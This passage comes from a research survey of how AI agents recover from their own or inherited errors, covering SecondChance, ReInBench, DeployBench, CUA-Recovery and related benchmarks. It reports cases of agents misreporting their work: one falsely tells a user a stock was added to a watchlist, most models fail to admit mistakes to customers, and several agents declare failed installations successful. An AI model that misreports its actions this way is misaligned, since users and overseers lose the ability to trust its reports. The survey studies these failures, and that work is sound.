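Deleting a failure is riskier still when the failed action changed something, because the record is then also evidence of the environment's state. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the record's content. In the first experiment, an agent had put a wrong entry into a plan, and another model took over. With the record unchanged, the new model got 50% of the next two or three outstanding entries right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for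 an uninformative note of the same length.

The researchers also rewrote the record so that the first agent seemed to have made the correct entry, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The score fell to 44%, even though the rewritten record contained the right value. Many runs reached the step limit, which may explain some of these differences. Still, the result shows that an agent can do worse with a tidier record than with a messy but accurate one.

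A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. After an agent had changed some data, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept or reversed the change, and either kept the success message or replaced it with an error message. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

| Message in the record | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
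| Failure | 45% | 38% |

In each column, the models did better when the message was true. An inherited history can therefore help or hurt, depending on how well it matches the environment, and histories from failed runs often match poorly. The planning experiment drew its cases from ordinary runs in which agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the plan contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as set. Anyone who took over one of these runs would read a success message for the wrong value.

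Recovery-Bench cannot separate these effects because it has no conditions with neutral text of equal length or a corrected record. It also never pairs the failed history with a clean environment, which would show whether the history alone does harm.

Recovery-Bench also doesn't tell agents the cause of the failure, so its results can't distinguish agents that misdiagnose the problem from those that understand it but can't fix it. In an experiment that Pakhomov and colleagues describe, Lin and colleagues varied this information by inserting hints into an agent's own record. Correction accuracy was 78.7% with a correct hint, 46.3% with a placebo hint and 35.6% with no hint, so much of the difficulty there was evidently in finding the error.

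### A stranger's mistakes and one's own

All the failures in the 2025 benchmark came from gpt-4o-mini, and none of the models tested had to continue its own failed run. This may matter less for language models than it would for people, who remember their own work but have to reconstruct a stranger's. A language model gets information about its earlier steps mainly from the record the harness provides, so if that record is complete, its own history and another model's can look much the same.

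The mistakes are likely to differ, though. A strong model may easily spot an error it would never have made, but when it looks for the cause of its own error, it may still have the misunderstanding that led to it. If so, Recovery-Bench makes recovery look easier than it would be in the model's own runs. But a weak agent may also leave a stranger and more extensive mess than a strong one would, which makes recovery look harder.

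The experiment with everyday apps comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, GPT-5.5 continued its own runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 continued runs that GPT-5.5 had begun. For both models, the effect of a success message depended on whether the change was really there. So a false record can affect a model whether it describes the model's own work or another's. The experiment doesn't show which kind of false record is worse, because the two models also differed in overall ability.

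Other studies have found mixed results on whether agents benefit from seeing their own failures. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier work in which even large models did worse when they could see their own mistakes. Yet the robot agents in *LEAF* recovered more often when they kept the history of their failed attempts. The value of the history probably depends on what the agent can learn from it. A robot's failed attempt at a task with one hidden cause can provide a useful clue, while a long, confused session by gpt-4o-mini may provide very little.

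Xie and colleagues used both kinds of failure in training. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first took over the small model's failed runs and produced about 10,000 successful repairs for the small model to learn from. The researchers' instructions to the stronger model described the failed history as its own. They then had the small model practise on its own failures, because its mistakes would change as it learned and a fixed collection would no longer match them. Even after this training, the small model recovered from no more than 32% of errors in planning, implementation, verification or managing time and resources, and its recovery rate was higher only for mistakes in using commands.

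Success after taking over another agent's failed run is useful evidence that an agent can repair an environment it did not damage, but it may not predict how the agent would handle its own mistakes. Dokme and colleagues note the same limit in SecondChance. Most agents in that benchmark also inherit another model's history, but each starts with a single identified error to repair.

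## SecondChance: the same mistake given to twelve models

SecondChance (November 2026) starts each run just after one known mistake, so Dokme and colleagues can check separately whether an agent repairs the mistake and whether it finishes the task. The mistakes are natural and silent. Twelve models continued from the same mistakes, with four different amounts of help.

### From recorded runs to checkpoints

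The tasks come from three existing benchmarks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service in which the agent can change the customer's account, and another language model, playing the customer, can change settings on a mock phone. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives agents a script of user requests to carry out in simulated systems, such as a trading account or a car's controls. AppWorld consists of nine simulated everyday apps, including Gmail and Spotify, which agents operate by writing code.

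Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at these tasks. A program flagged 1,886 possible errors, such as a value an agent had moved away from the reference solution or an unwanted record in a database. An AI scan then picked out the doubtful ones for individual review. Dokme and colleagues screened successful attempts as well as failed ones, since an agent can pass a task's test despite an earlier mistake. They selected 129 errors across a range of environments, error types and model sizes, without looking at how later agents handled them.

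For each error, a checkpoint stores the environment's state immediately after the mistake and the history the agent had seen. The harness restores both, verifies the result and lets another model continue. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer responds to what the new agent says instead of repeating recorded replies.

Of the 129 errors, 27 were reviewed individually. The other 102 were checked only by the program and the AI scan, so a few may be actions that a person would not call mistakes.

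### Errors that an agent cannot undo

Some mistakes cannot be undone, so an agent's failure to undo one does not show that it missed a fix. Dokme and colleagues therefore labelled each error before testing any model. They called an error fixable if they had found a sequence of actions that undid it and had run it from the checkpoint. They called an error impossible to fix if they could prove that no permitted sequence would work. They labelled many errors "unknown" because they had found no fix but could not prove that none existed.

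| Environment | Fixable | Impossible | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18 | 4 | 16 | 38 |
| BFCL | 19 | 11 | 7 | 37 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 0 | 34 | 54 |
| All | 57 | 15 | 57 | 129 |

In one of the impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can cancel an order but cannot delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so no action can return the account to exactly its earlier state.

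This definition of repair is strict. Most people would be satisfied if the agent cancelled the order and admitted the mistake, but the benchmark would still count that run as a failure to recover. The labels seem reliable under this definition, since no model in any condition corrected an error labelled impossible. Models corrected only four of the 57 errors labelled unknown, so many of those may also be impossible to repair.

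Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the BFCL trajectories to see whether the error could still be fixed after each later step. In nine, the error could not be fixed once it was made, so only prevention would have helped. In 14, the agent could still have fixed it at the end, and for the other seven the answer is unknown.

### Roaming on the wrong phone line

The roaming mistake mentioned earlier is one of the checkpoints. It is easy to make in τ²-bench because an account can have several lines. One customer has three, L1001 to L1003, and the number he gives when he contacts support belongs to L1002. The company's rules require agents to enable roaming at no charge for travelling customers. If the agent passes L1001 to the roaming tool, the call is valid and the tool returns a success message, but the customer's own line, L1002, hasn't changed.

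A new agent takes over at this point in one of four conditions. With no help, it sees only the conversation so far. With a notice, it also reads one sentence: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake." With the location, the sentence also identifies the faulty tool call, its arguments and its position in the conversation. With repair guidance, the agent gets a plan based on the history, the company's rules and information that its tools can return. The plan is to explain the error to the customer and ask permission before correcting it. If no fix exists, the plan includes that fact, and the steps are instead to tell the customer, limit the harm and finish the rest of the task.

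Correction means that the effect of the chosen error is gone when the run ends. In the roaming case, roaming must be off again on the line where it was turned on by mistake. Task success means that the run passes the original benchmark's test. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues test only conditions in the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. Complete recovery requires correction and task success, and the agent must also have told the customer about the error, made no false claims and changed nothing else without authorization. The table shows how these measures can differ in the roaming case.

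| What the agent does | Task success | Correction | Complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the customer's phone working but leaves roaming on for the wrong line | Yes | No | No |
| Turns roaming off on the wrong line but leaves the phone without data | No | Yes | No |
| Does both repairs but never mentions the mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does both repairs and tells the customer about the mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes |

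BFCL and AppWorld have no live customer, so complete recovery there requires only correction, task success and no damage to protected data.

### What the twelve models did

Ten of the models have open weights and ran on all 129 checkpoints. The other two, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, are hosted OpenAI models and ran only on the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran once per checkpoint in each condition, for a total of 5,760 continuations. The table gives the results for all models together (1,437 runs per condition after a few exclusions) and for the best model, GPT-6.1-sol (75 runs per condition).

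| Help | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) | 16 (21%) | 12 (16%) |
| Notice | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) | 16 (21%) | 11 (15%) |
| Location | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) | 20 (27%) | 12 (16%) |
| Repair guidance | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) | 32 (43%) | 20 (27%) |

Across all models, notifying agents of the error or giving them its location barely changed how often they corrected it. Repair guidance raised the correction rate more than fivefold, but from a very low level, and fewer than half of the corrected runs ended in complete recovery.

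These percentages understate the ability of the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, because about half of the 75 checkpoints have no known fix. On the 37 that do, it corrected 81% of the errors with guidance and completed 54% of the recoveries. Six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10% of these recoveries with guidance, and nine corrected nothing without it. Including failed attempts, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 model calls per complete recovery, while Llama-3.3-70B used 415.

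Recovery also depended heavily on the kind of error. In AppWorld, models with guidance restored a record that an agent had deleted in only 2 of 60 runs, but removed an unwanted record from an app unrelated to the task in 11 of 40. In BFCL, models with guidance corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

### Passing the task with the error still in place

Task success was a poor guide to whether an agent had repaired its error. In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of those left the original error in place. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, that test checks the final database against several hand-written assertions, so it could miss an error that no assertion covers. Some of the flagged actions may also not have been errors, since most were not reviewed individually.

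The telecom tasks give clearer evidence, because all the fixable errors there have a known remedy and nearly all involve a change to the wrong thing, such as the wrong phone line. In a supporting experiment, Dokme and colleagues ran several models three times on each of these 18 checkpoints, for 54 runs per model in each condition. Without help, GPT-5.5, which was not in the main study, passed the task's test in 36 runs but corrected the error in none of them. It would look fairly capable if judged by first-attempt success. GPT-6.1-sol passed in 50 runs and corrected the error in 27.

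Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. It could follow instructions for undoing the mistake but could not finish the customer's task. With guidance, it corrected 10 of the 38 errors in τ²-bench, but none of those ten runs was a complete recovery because the customer still did not have what they had asked for. When the test was repeated, it made 34 corrections in 54 runs, again with no complete recovery.

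Models also differed in what they told the customer. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol admitted the mistake in 74% of its runs without guidance. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though two thirds of those runs included a notice or the location. With guidance, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its runs but never corrected it. In 26% of its runs, that model also changed the affected account or line again, for example by buying data for the wrong line, which may have made matters worse. Dokme and colleagues did not judge whether each of these further changes was a mistake.

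### How often agents notice a silent error

An agent that leaves a silent error in place may have missed it, or noticed it and done nothing. SecondChance cannot fully separate these cases because correcting an error unaided requires both noticing and repairing it. Two studies from October 2026 measured noticing directly, but they used planted errors.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted one fault per run in 24 BFCL tasks and tested six models. Some faults returned an error message, while others were silent: the call worked but returned a wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault. They also falsely reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool call had succeeded. If they raise false alarms at the same rate in runs with silent faults, they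 noticed only about 44% of those faults. A language model judged whether agents had noticed a problem, and its labels agreed with a person's in 86% of cases.

Noticing a fault was only weakly associated with recovering from it. Among faults of the same type, runs in which the agent noticed had about 1.5 times the odds of ending in the right state, but this advantage became uncertain once Kraishan also controlled for the model. The measure of recovery was noisy because it compared each run with a separate fault-free run by the same model, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. It also missed much of the harm from silent faults. The fault changed only the value the agent read, so an agent could give the user false information while leaving the database correct.

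*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to SecondChance. Ten models took over the same recorded e-commerce workflows at the same points, 167 in all. At each point, the history contained the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. In one example of a wrong value, a tool that should describe a user's interest as "local sports" returns "blockchain" because one of the football videos the user watched mentioned a blockchain product. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with correct values, 51% to 56% with an explicit failure, and 28% to 40% with a wrong value.

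Models noticed the wrong value in 21% to 34% of runs. This is lower than in Kraishan's study, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also did something to deal with it. Agents that noticed the error often did not call the tool again to get a fresh value, although this would usually have solved the problem. They completed the task 65.5% of the time when they called the tool again and 38.7% when they didn't. Some agents obtained usable information and then lost it, for example by merging two topics when the task asked for one.

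Asking agents to check their results had mixed effects. Kraishan added one line telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result, and their detection of silent errors stayed at about 60%. Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the agent considered whether to trust each result. All three models they tried noticed more errors and fetched fresh values more often, but task success did not improve for Claude Opus 4.8 and improved only slightly for the other two. So better detection alone would probably not fix most silent errors.

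### What graded help can separate

The four conditions in SecondChance work a little like a series of hints. If an agent fails only because it doesn't realise anything is wrong, the notice should be enough. If it also can't find the mistake, it needs the location. If only the guidance helps, the agent was missing something else that the guidance provides.

GPT-6.1-sol fits this pattern on the fixable telecom errors. In 54 runs per condition, it corrected 27 errors without help, 33 with a notice, 38 with the location and 49 with guidance. So some of its failures came from not detecting the error, and others from not locating it. GPT-5.5 corrected 0, 0, 1 and 29 errors in the same four conditions. Even when told exactly which tool call was wrong, it left that call's effect in place in 53 of 54 runs, though it passed the task's test in 34. It probably carried out the customer's request on the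 right line and did not treat the wrong one as needing cleanup.

This differs from an influential earlier result. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models were poor at locating mistakes in written reasoning but could correct them once they knew the location. In that experiment, a model could go back to the faulty step and write a better one. An agent's mistake has already changed the environment, so the agent also has to undo that change, for example by turning roaming off on the wrong line.

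The notice and the location also indicate only that an action was a mistake and include no instruction to repair anything. Repair guidance adds the reason the action was wrong, the steps to undo it and an explicit instruction to act, all at once, so when guidance helps, it is unclear which of these the agent was missing.

To narrow this down, Dokme and colleagues also gave ten open-weight models different kinds of help on 18 fixable BFCL errors, for 180 runs in each condition.

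| Condition | Corrected | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 3 |
| Repair guidance | 48 | 27 |
| Guidance with the exact corrective calls | 74 | 33 |
| Harness makes the correction first | 163 | 83 |

Even when the guidance listed the exact calls to make, the models failed to correct the error in 106 of 180 runs. Poor diagnosis cannot explain those failures, since the models only had to copy the calls. When the harness fixed the error for them, the models finished fewer than half of the tasks, and in 17 runs the correction was no longer in place at the end. The same models had solved 64 of 180 from a clean start, so much of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves. The weaker models' low rates of complete recovery therefore partly reflect their ordinary ability. UndoBench removes this effect by counting only tasks that the agent can do when there is no fault.

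The effect of giving the location also depends on whether the agent must get the customer's agreement before a repair. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries on the fixable telecom errors rose from 20 without help to 27 with a notice and 32 with the location. Under a stricter rule, which requires the agent to explain the mistake and get the customer's agreement before repairing it, they fell from 9 to 7 to 2. Once GPT-6.1-sol knew where the error was, it usually fixed it straight away and told the customer afterwards. With guidance that told it to ask first, it met the stricter rule in 43 of 54 runs.

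None of the conditions measures whether the agent can explain the cause of the error. No condition gives the cause without also giving a repair, and no score depends on the agent's explanation. An agent gets credit for admitting the mistake if it tells the customer that an earlier change was wrong, whether or not it says why. It can also succeed without knowing the full cause. To undo the roaming mistake, it has to recognize that L1001 is not the customer's line, but it doesn't need to know whether the earlier agent misread the account or took the first line on the list. That difference would matter if the same confusion could cause another mistake later in the task.

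Other benchmarks test explanation more directly. ParaRecover scores whether an agent finds the root cause. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, lists several benchmarks in which models trace a failure through a recorded run. In one of these, CUADebug, the agent also tries again using a diagnosis.

### How far the results reach

The main study has only one run for each combination of model, checkpoint and condition, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-6.1-sol's advantage is too large to be due to chance. The repeated runs confirm that advantage on the fixable telecom errors, and they also confirm that guidance helps much more than a notice or the location.

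The choice of models is a larger limitation. Both hosted models in the main study come from OpenAI, and neither ran on AppWorld. Their results differ so much that they cannot represent the strongest models in general. Dokme and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it to low effort for the OpenAI and Qwen3 models. More reasoning might help, although in Kraishan's study, models with reasoning noticed fewer faults than closely related models without it and recovered no more often.

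The fixable errors are fairly simple and typically involve a single field or effect. All 18 in τ²-bench come from 14 telecom tasks, and 17 of the 18 are changes to the wrong thing, so the detailed telecom results mostly cover one kind of mistake. An agent that handles it well might still struggle with an error that has spread through several systems.

SecondChance shares Recovery-Bench's limitation of relying on inherited histories, which matters most for the best model, GPT-6.1-sol. The ten open-weight models made all the original mistakes, so GPT-6.1-sol never had to repair one of its own.

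## Recovery in ordinary runs: ReInBench and DeployBench

Researchers can also study recovery without setting up errors, by reading records of runs that agents made for other purposes. These records contain errors in their natural proportions, and each agent has to deal with its own mistakes. However, researchers can't control the errors, and two runs rarely contain the same one. SecondChance, by contrast, gave twelve models the same mistake from a single checkpoint.

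### Labelling onset, recognition and recovery

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench from 1,259 recorded runs and identified 1,403 errors in them. 986 of the runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a browser and desktop applications. The other 273 come from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites.

Each error has up to three labels. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the problem or clearly tries to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the environment meets a written criterion for that error, which describes what the annotators should be able to observe once the problem is gone. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's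 site at step 8 to resume the search.

An agent can recover by reversing the mistake or by finding another valid route. Several failed repairs followed by a successful one count as a single error, but if the problem comes back after a successful repair, it counts as a new error.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the runs independently. Automatic checks and a further review by a language model then flagged doubtful labels. Three researchers (two doctoral students and a master's student) each checked every label without seeing the others' judgments. Where the two models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels by discussion.

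This is much more human checking than SecondChance had, but the researchers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have influenced them. Duan and colleagues do not report how often the three agreed. An error that both models overlooked was also unlikely to enter the dataset.

### How often agents recovered, and how fast

Agents recovered from 659 of the 1,202 errors in OSWorld (54.8%) and from 66 of the 201 errors on websites (32.8%). The table breaks the results down by model. The per-run figures are calculated from the published counts.

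| Model and tasks | Errors per run | Errors recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, websites | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer overall. Recovery rates should therefore be reported with error counts. On the tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%, so differences in tasks don't fully explain the improvement between them.

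The gap between OSWorld and the websites is harder to interpret because the model, the harness and the tasks all differ. The website records, unlike those from OSWorld, include no screenshots, so the annotators may have been unable to confirm some real recoveries.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the GPT-5 runs date from August 2025. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 computer-use agents had passed human performance on many standard benchmarks. The rates in ReInBench are therefore a poor guide to what current agents do, although the patterns within the data may still hold.

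When agents recovered, they were usually quick. The median time from onset to recovery was two steps in OSWorld and three on websites. Recognition typically came about one step after the error, and in OSWorld 73.3% of the errors agents visibly recognised were gone within two further steps. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps in OSWorld and 48 on websites.

These medians cover only the errors from which agents recovered. On websites, agents never recovered from two thirds of their errors. The median is therefore not a forecast that an agent will fix a new error within two or three steps.

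Whether an agent will recover can be partly predicted when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that uses the task and up to five steps ending at the error. On a score that averages performance on recovered and unrecovered errors, it reached 73% to 74% for the three OSWorld models, while a language model that simply read the same steps scored 62% to 73%. A supervisor could use these predictions to decide when to step in, but Duan and colleagues did not test whether stepping in would help.

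### Recovery and finishing the task

Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion, as scored by the benchmark, in 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none.

The groups differ in more than recovery, so this comparison doesn't show that partial recovery is worthless. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, so the middle group consists of messier runs and probably of harder tasks. Difficulty may also explain part of the 60.0%, because errors are easier to fix on easy tasks, which are also easier to finish. A fifth of the runs with no recovery still passed, so some of the errors evidently did not matter to the final test.

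The verdicts are not fully reliable either. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the scoring program rejected a valid result. So some agents that seemed to recover and then fail may have finished the task.

Recovery is also linked to success in coding. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) examines 1,805 runs by eight models on the company's own benchmark, using a language model to label the errors. Successful runs still averaged 2.09 errors, compared with 2.71 in failed runs, but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% of those in failed runs. The company concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates successful runs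 from failed ones.

That conclusion is partly circular, since a run with a fatal error that the agent never fixed could hardly have succeeded. Many failures also remain unexplained. The numbers imply an average of about 0.7 unrecovered errors per failed run, so more than a quarter of the failed runs must have had none and failed for some reason that the labels missed, perhaps a silent error.

In the same data, recovery depended heavily on what went wrong. Agents recovered from 96% of errors caused by lacking permission to run a file, which come with a clear message and have a standard fix. They recovered from only 16% of failures to look up a server's address, which an agent often cannot fix.

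### After a failed command

Software installation allows a closer look at how agents respond to announced errors, because the shell, the program that runs typed commands, returns a code for success or failure. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 51 tasks, each with a published research paper, its code and a fresh virtual machine. The agent has to get the software working without Docker, which could supply a ready-made environment. A hidden test then runs a short version of an experiment from the paper. Five models attempted every task in the same harness, OpenHands.

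A command counts as failed if it returns an error code or if the harness stops waiting before it finishes. A program then reads the agent's next few actions and assigns one of five labels:

- Inspect: the agent reads logs, source files, documentation or settings.
- Adapt: it changes the command or the environment before trying again.
- Loop: it keeps waiting for an unfinished command, or keeps failing without changing much.
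- Abort/Finish: it stops or writes its final report.
- Other: it repeats exactly the same command, or does something that fits none of the other labels.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failed commands | Inspect | Adapt | Loop | Abort/Finish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 189 | 72% | 18% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 375 | 47% | 19% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
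| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 1,748 | 10% | 13% | 74% | 1% | 1% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 192 | 15% | 8% | 40% | 36% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 305 | 46% | 27% | 12% | 13% | 1% |

Exact retries were rare. They followed at most 37 of the 2,809 failed commands, the number labeled "Other", not counting any repeats of commands that had timed out. But agents can also retry blindly by trying variants without first looking into the failure, and the program labels most of those attempts "Adapt". If an agent reads a log and then changes the command, the program labels the response "Inspect", because that label takes priority.

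Inspection is associated with success, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In successful runs, agents inspected after 30.5% of failed commands, compared with 22.3% in failed runs. They also adapted more often (22.5% against 14.1%) and looped less (41.0% against 56.9%). However, Gemini-3.1-Pro accounts for 62% of failed commands and failed 37 of its 51 tasks, so the figures for failed runs largely describe that one model. Comparing successful and failed runs by the same model would provide better evidence.

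Models that inspected more did not always solve more tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did the most of both, but GPT-5.4-Mini inspected about as often as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and solved a sixth as many tasks. One case suggests that this is because a model can find a problem by reading the error messages and still be unable to solve it. An old storage system would not compile because it relied on functions that had since been removed from a library. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simple incompatibilities but not the main one, then stopped and honestly reported that the job was only partly done. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement for the missing functions, changed eight other files and got the system working.

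Gemini's high share of loops partly reflects how it used the harness. OpenHands lets the model set a time limit for each command. GPT-5.3-Codex set one for every command, and Gemini set one for 2%. As a result, the harness stopped waiting for unfinished commands 1,299 times with Gemini and 10 times with GPT-5.3-Codex, so many of Gemini's "failed" commands may just have been slow.

The successful runs contained about six failed commands each, so a first-attempt success on these tasks usually includes some recovery. Of the 181 failed runs, the agent chose to end 102, and it reported success in 60 of those. In one of those 60, GPT-5.3-Codex checked an installation with a toy model it had written. The check passed, but the paper's experiment needed a library that the agent had never installed. No command had failed for lack of that library, so the labels could not capture the mistake.

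### Errors that stay hidden

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), since retitled *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, examined errors that can stay hidden for many steps. Six agents each attempted 184 tasks three times in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications, including a bank, email and a calendar. When an agent failed all three attempts at a task, the researchers kept the one that had come closest, which gave them 619 failed runs.

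For each of these, people marked the root cause, the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. One agent needed figures from the most recent tax return but opened the 2023 return, although the 2024 return was on the same page. Another created five events in the computer's own calendar instead of the shared one, so nobody received an invitation. Errors in planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of the root causes, and faulty execution, such as a misplaced click, for 19.1%. Errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident.

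The researchers then had each agent resume its own failed run without a warning, at up to six points between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. This addresses a limitation of Recovery-Bench and SecondChance, where most agents inherited another model's mistakes. An attempt counted as a recovery only if the agent finished the whole task, which happened in 102 of 2,250 attempts (4.5%). Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in 21.7%, while the two weakest agents each recovered in fewer than 1%.

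The 4.5% is compatible with the 54.8% in ReInBench because the two figures cover different sets of errors. Duan and colleagues counted every error they found in ordinary runs, including trivial ones that the agent fixed at once. Hu and colleagues kept only errors that the agent had failed to undo, from tasks that it had failed three times, and they also required the agent to finish the task.

Agents that started immediately after the mistake recovered in 7.8% of attempts, and those that started 25 steps later recovered in none of 180. Delay probably makes recovery harder, because other work comes to depend on the error and the agent can no longer see the early screenshots. But the later starting points include only errors that had not yet become evident, so the cases themselves were harder.

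Hints helped more than they did in SecondChance. From the 619 starting points right after the mistake, the agents recovered 48 times unaided, 63 times when told that an earlier step was wrong, and 86 times when told which step was wrong and the type of error. One likely reason is that these hints included an explicit instruction to fix the error, and the notice in SecondChance did not. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in only 24 of 51 cases with the most detailed hint, so finding the error was not its only difficulty.

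The model ranking warrants some caution. In an earlier version of the study, which had a lower step limit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.7% or less at every starting point, even with three tries.

### Public reports of recovery in real use

Benchmarks don't show what happens when people use agents for their own work. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews evidence from public sources up to November 9, 2026 about 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes (software that keeps agents running over long periods) and 12 research systems. It covers eight recovery mechanisms, including resuming from a saved state, undoing changes, retrying, asking a person for approval and keeping a log.

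The review grades the strongest public evidence for each system and mechanism. In 128 cases, this was a report by an identifiable user who had relied on the mechanism in a real run. Of these reports, 19 describe full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, and 10 are unclear. All 128 concern the harnesses and runtimes. For the research systems, the review found benchmark tests but no reports of recovery in real use.

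These figures are not a failure rate, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site. People file issues when something breaks, and users whose agent resumed without trouble had little reason to file one. AI agents also produced the review's first labels. Two models graded the evidence separately and gave the same grade for 298 of 400 combinations of system and mechanism. The author then checked every final label, without a second human reviewer.

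The reports reflect the software at least as much as the models. One user of the coding harness Aider ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In the harness Kilo Code, the revert function reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. An agent could diagnose its mistake perfectly, call a function like these and still leave the user worse off. Only one of the 27 reports about resuming from a saved state describes full recovery. Typical problems were stale lock files and lost settings, which have little to do with the model's reasoning.

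Logs had the best record, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no outright failures, but in those cases a person used the log to diagnose and repair the run. None of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offers a general way to offset an agent's actions in an outside system, for example by refunding a payment, so an agent that makes a mistake there has to work out a remedy with its ordinary tools.

### What behaviour reveals about diagnosis

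Operators reading logs and researchers reading trajectories both have to infer what an agent understood from what it wrote and did. Of the 725 recoveries in ReInBench, 172 occurred without visible recognition. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined shopping agent that has already established that one product is too expensive and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two pages before eventually picking the right product. The agent may have noticed that it was repeating itself, or it may just have moved on without noticing.

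The other 553 recoveries don't show that the agent diagnosed its error either. An agent counts as recognising an error if it acknowledges that something went wrong, even if it doesn't know why. Recognition labels also depend on how much reasoning the harness records. Hu and colleagues point this out about their own measure of awareness, although all six of their agents wrote out some reasoning before each action. In 53 of 245 randomly sampled resumed runs, human judges found that the agent had recognised a problem with the earlier work. They could have missed agents that noticed a problem and changed course without saying so.

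After recovering from one error, agents in ReInBench recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agents reuse what they learned, but an agent that had understood the cause of the first error might not have made the same kind again. The types of error that recur after a recovery may also be easier to fix.

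Labels based on commands have the opposite weakness, since they record what the agent did but not why. In DeployBench, listing the files in a folder shortly after a failure counts as inspection, even if the agent wasn't looking for the cause. Waiting is just as hard to interpret. It is sensible while a long compilation finishes, but in one run from *CUA-Recovery*, the agent waited 96 times in front of an empty prompt, insisting that a command was still running when it had never reached the terminal. A reader can detect this misdiagnosis only by comparing the agent's written explanation with the screen.

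A trajectory also contains only one continuation, so a reader cannot tell whether the repair was necessary. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) addresses this by comparing outcomes with and without a recovery operation from the same starting state, since the same operation can save one run and cause another to fail. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests the repaired state instead of relying on a reader's judgment. It replays the same later actions and counts the state as restored if they produce the same results as they would in the intended state. An agent could still pass that test without knowing what had gone wrong.

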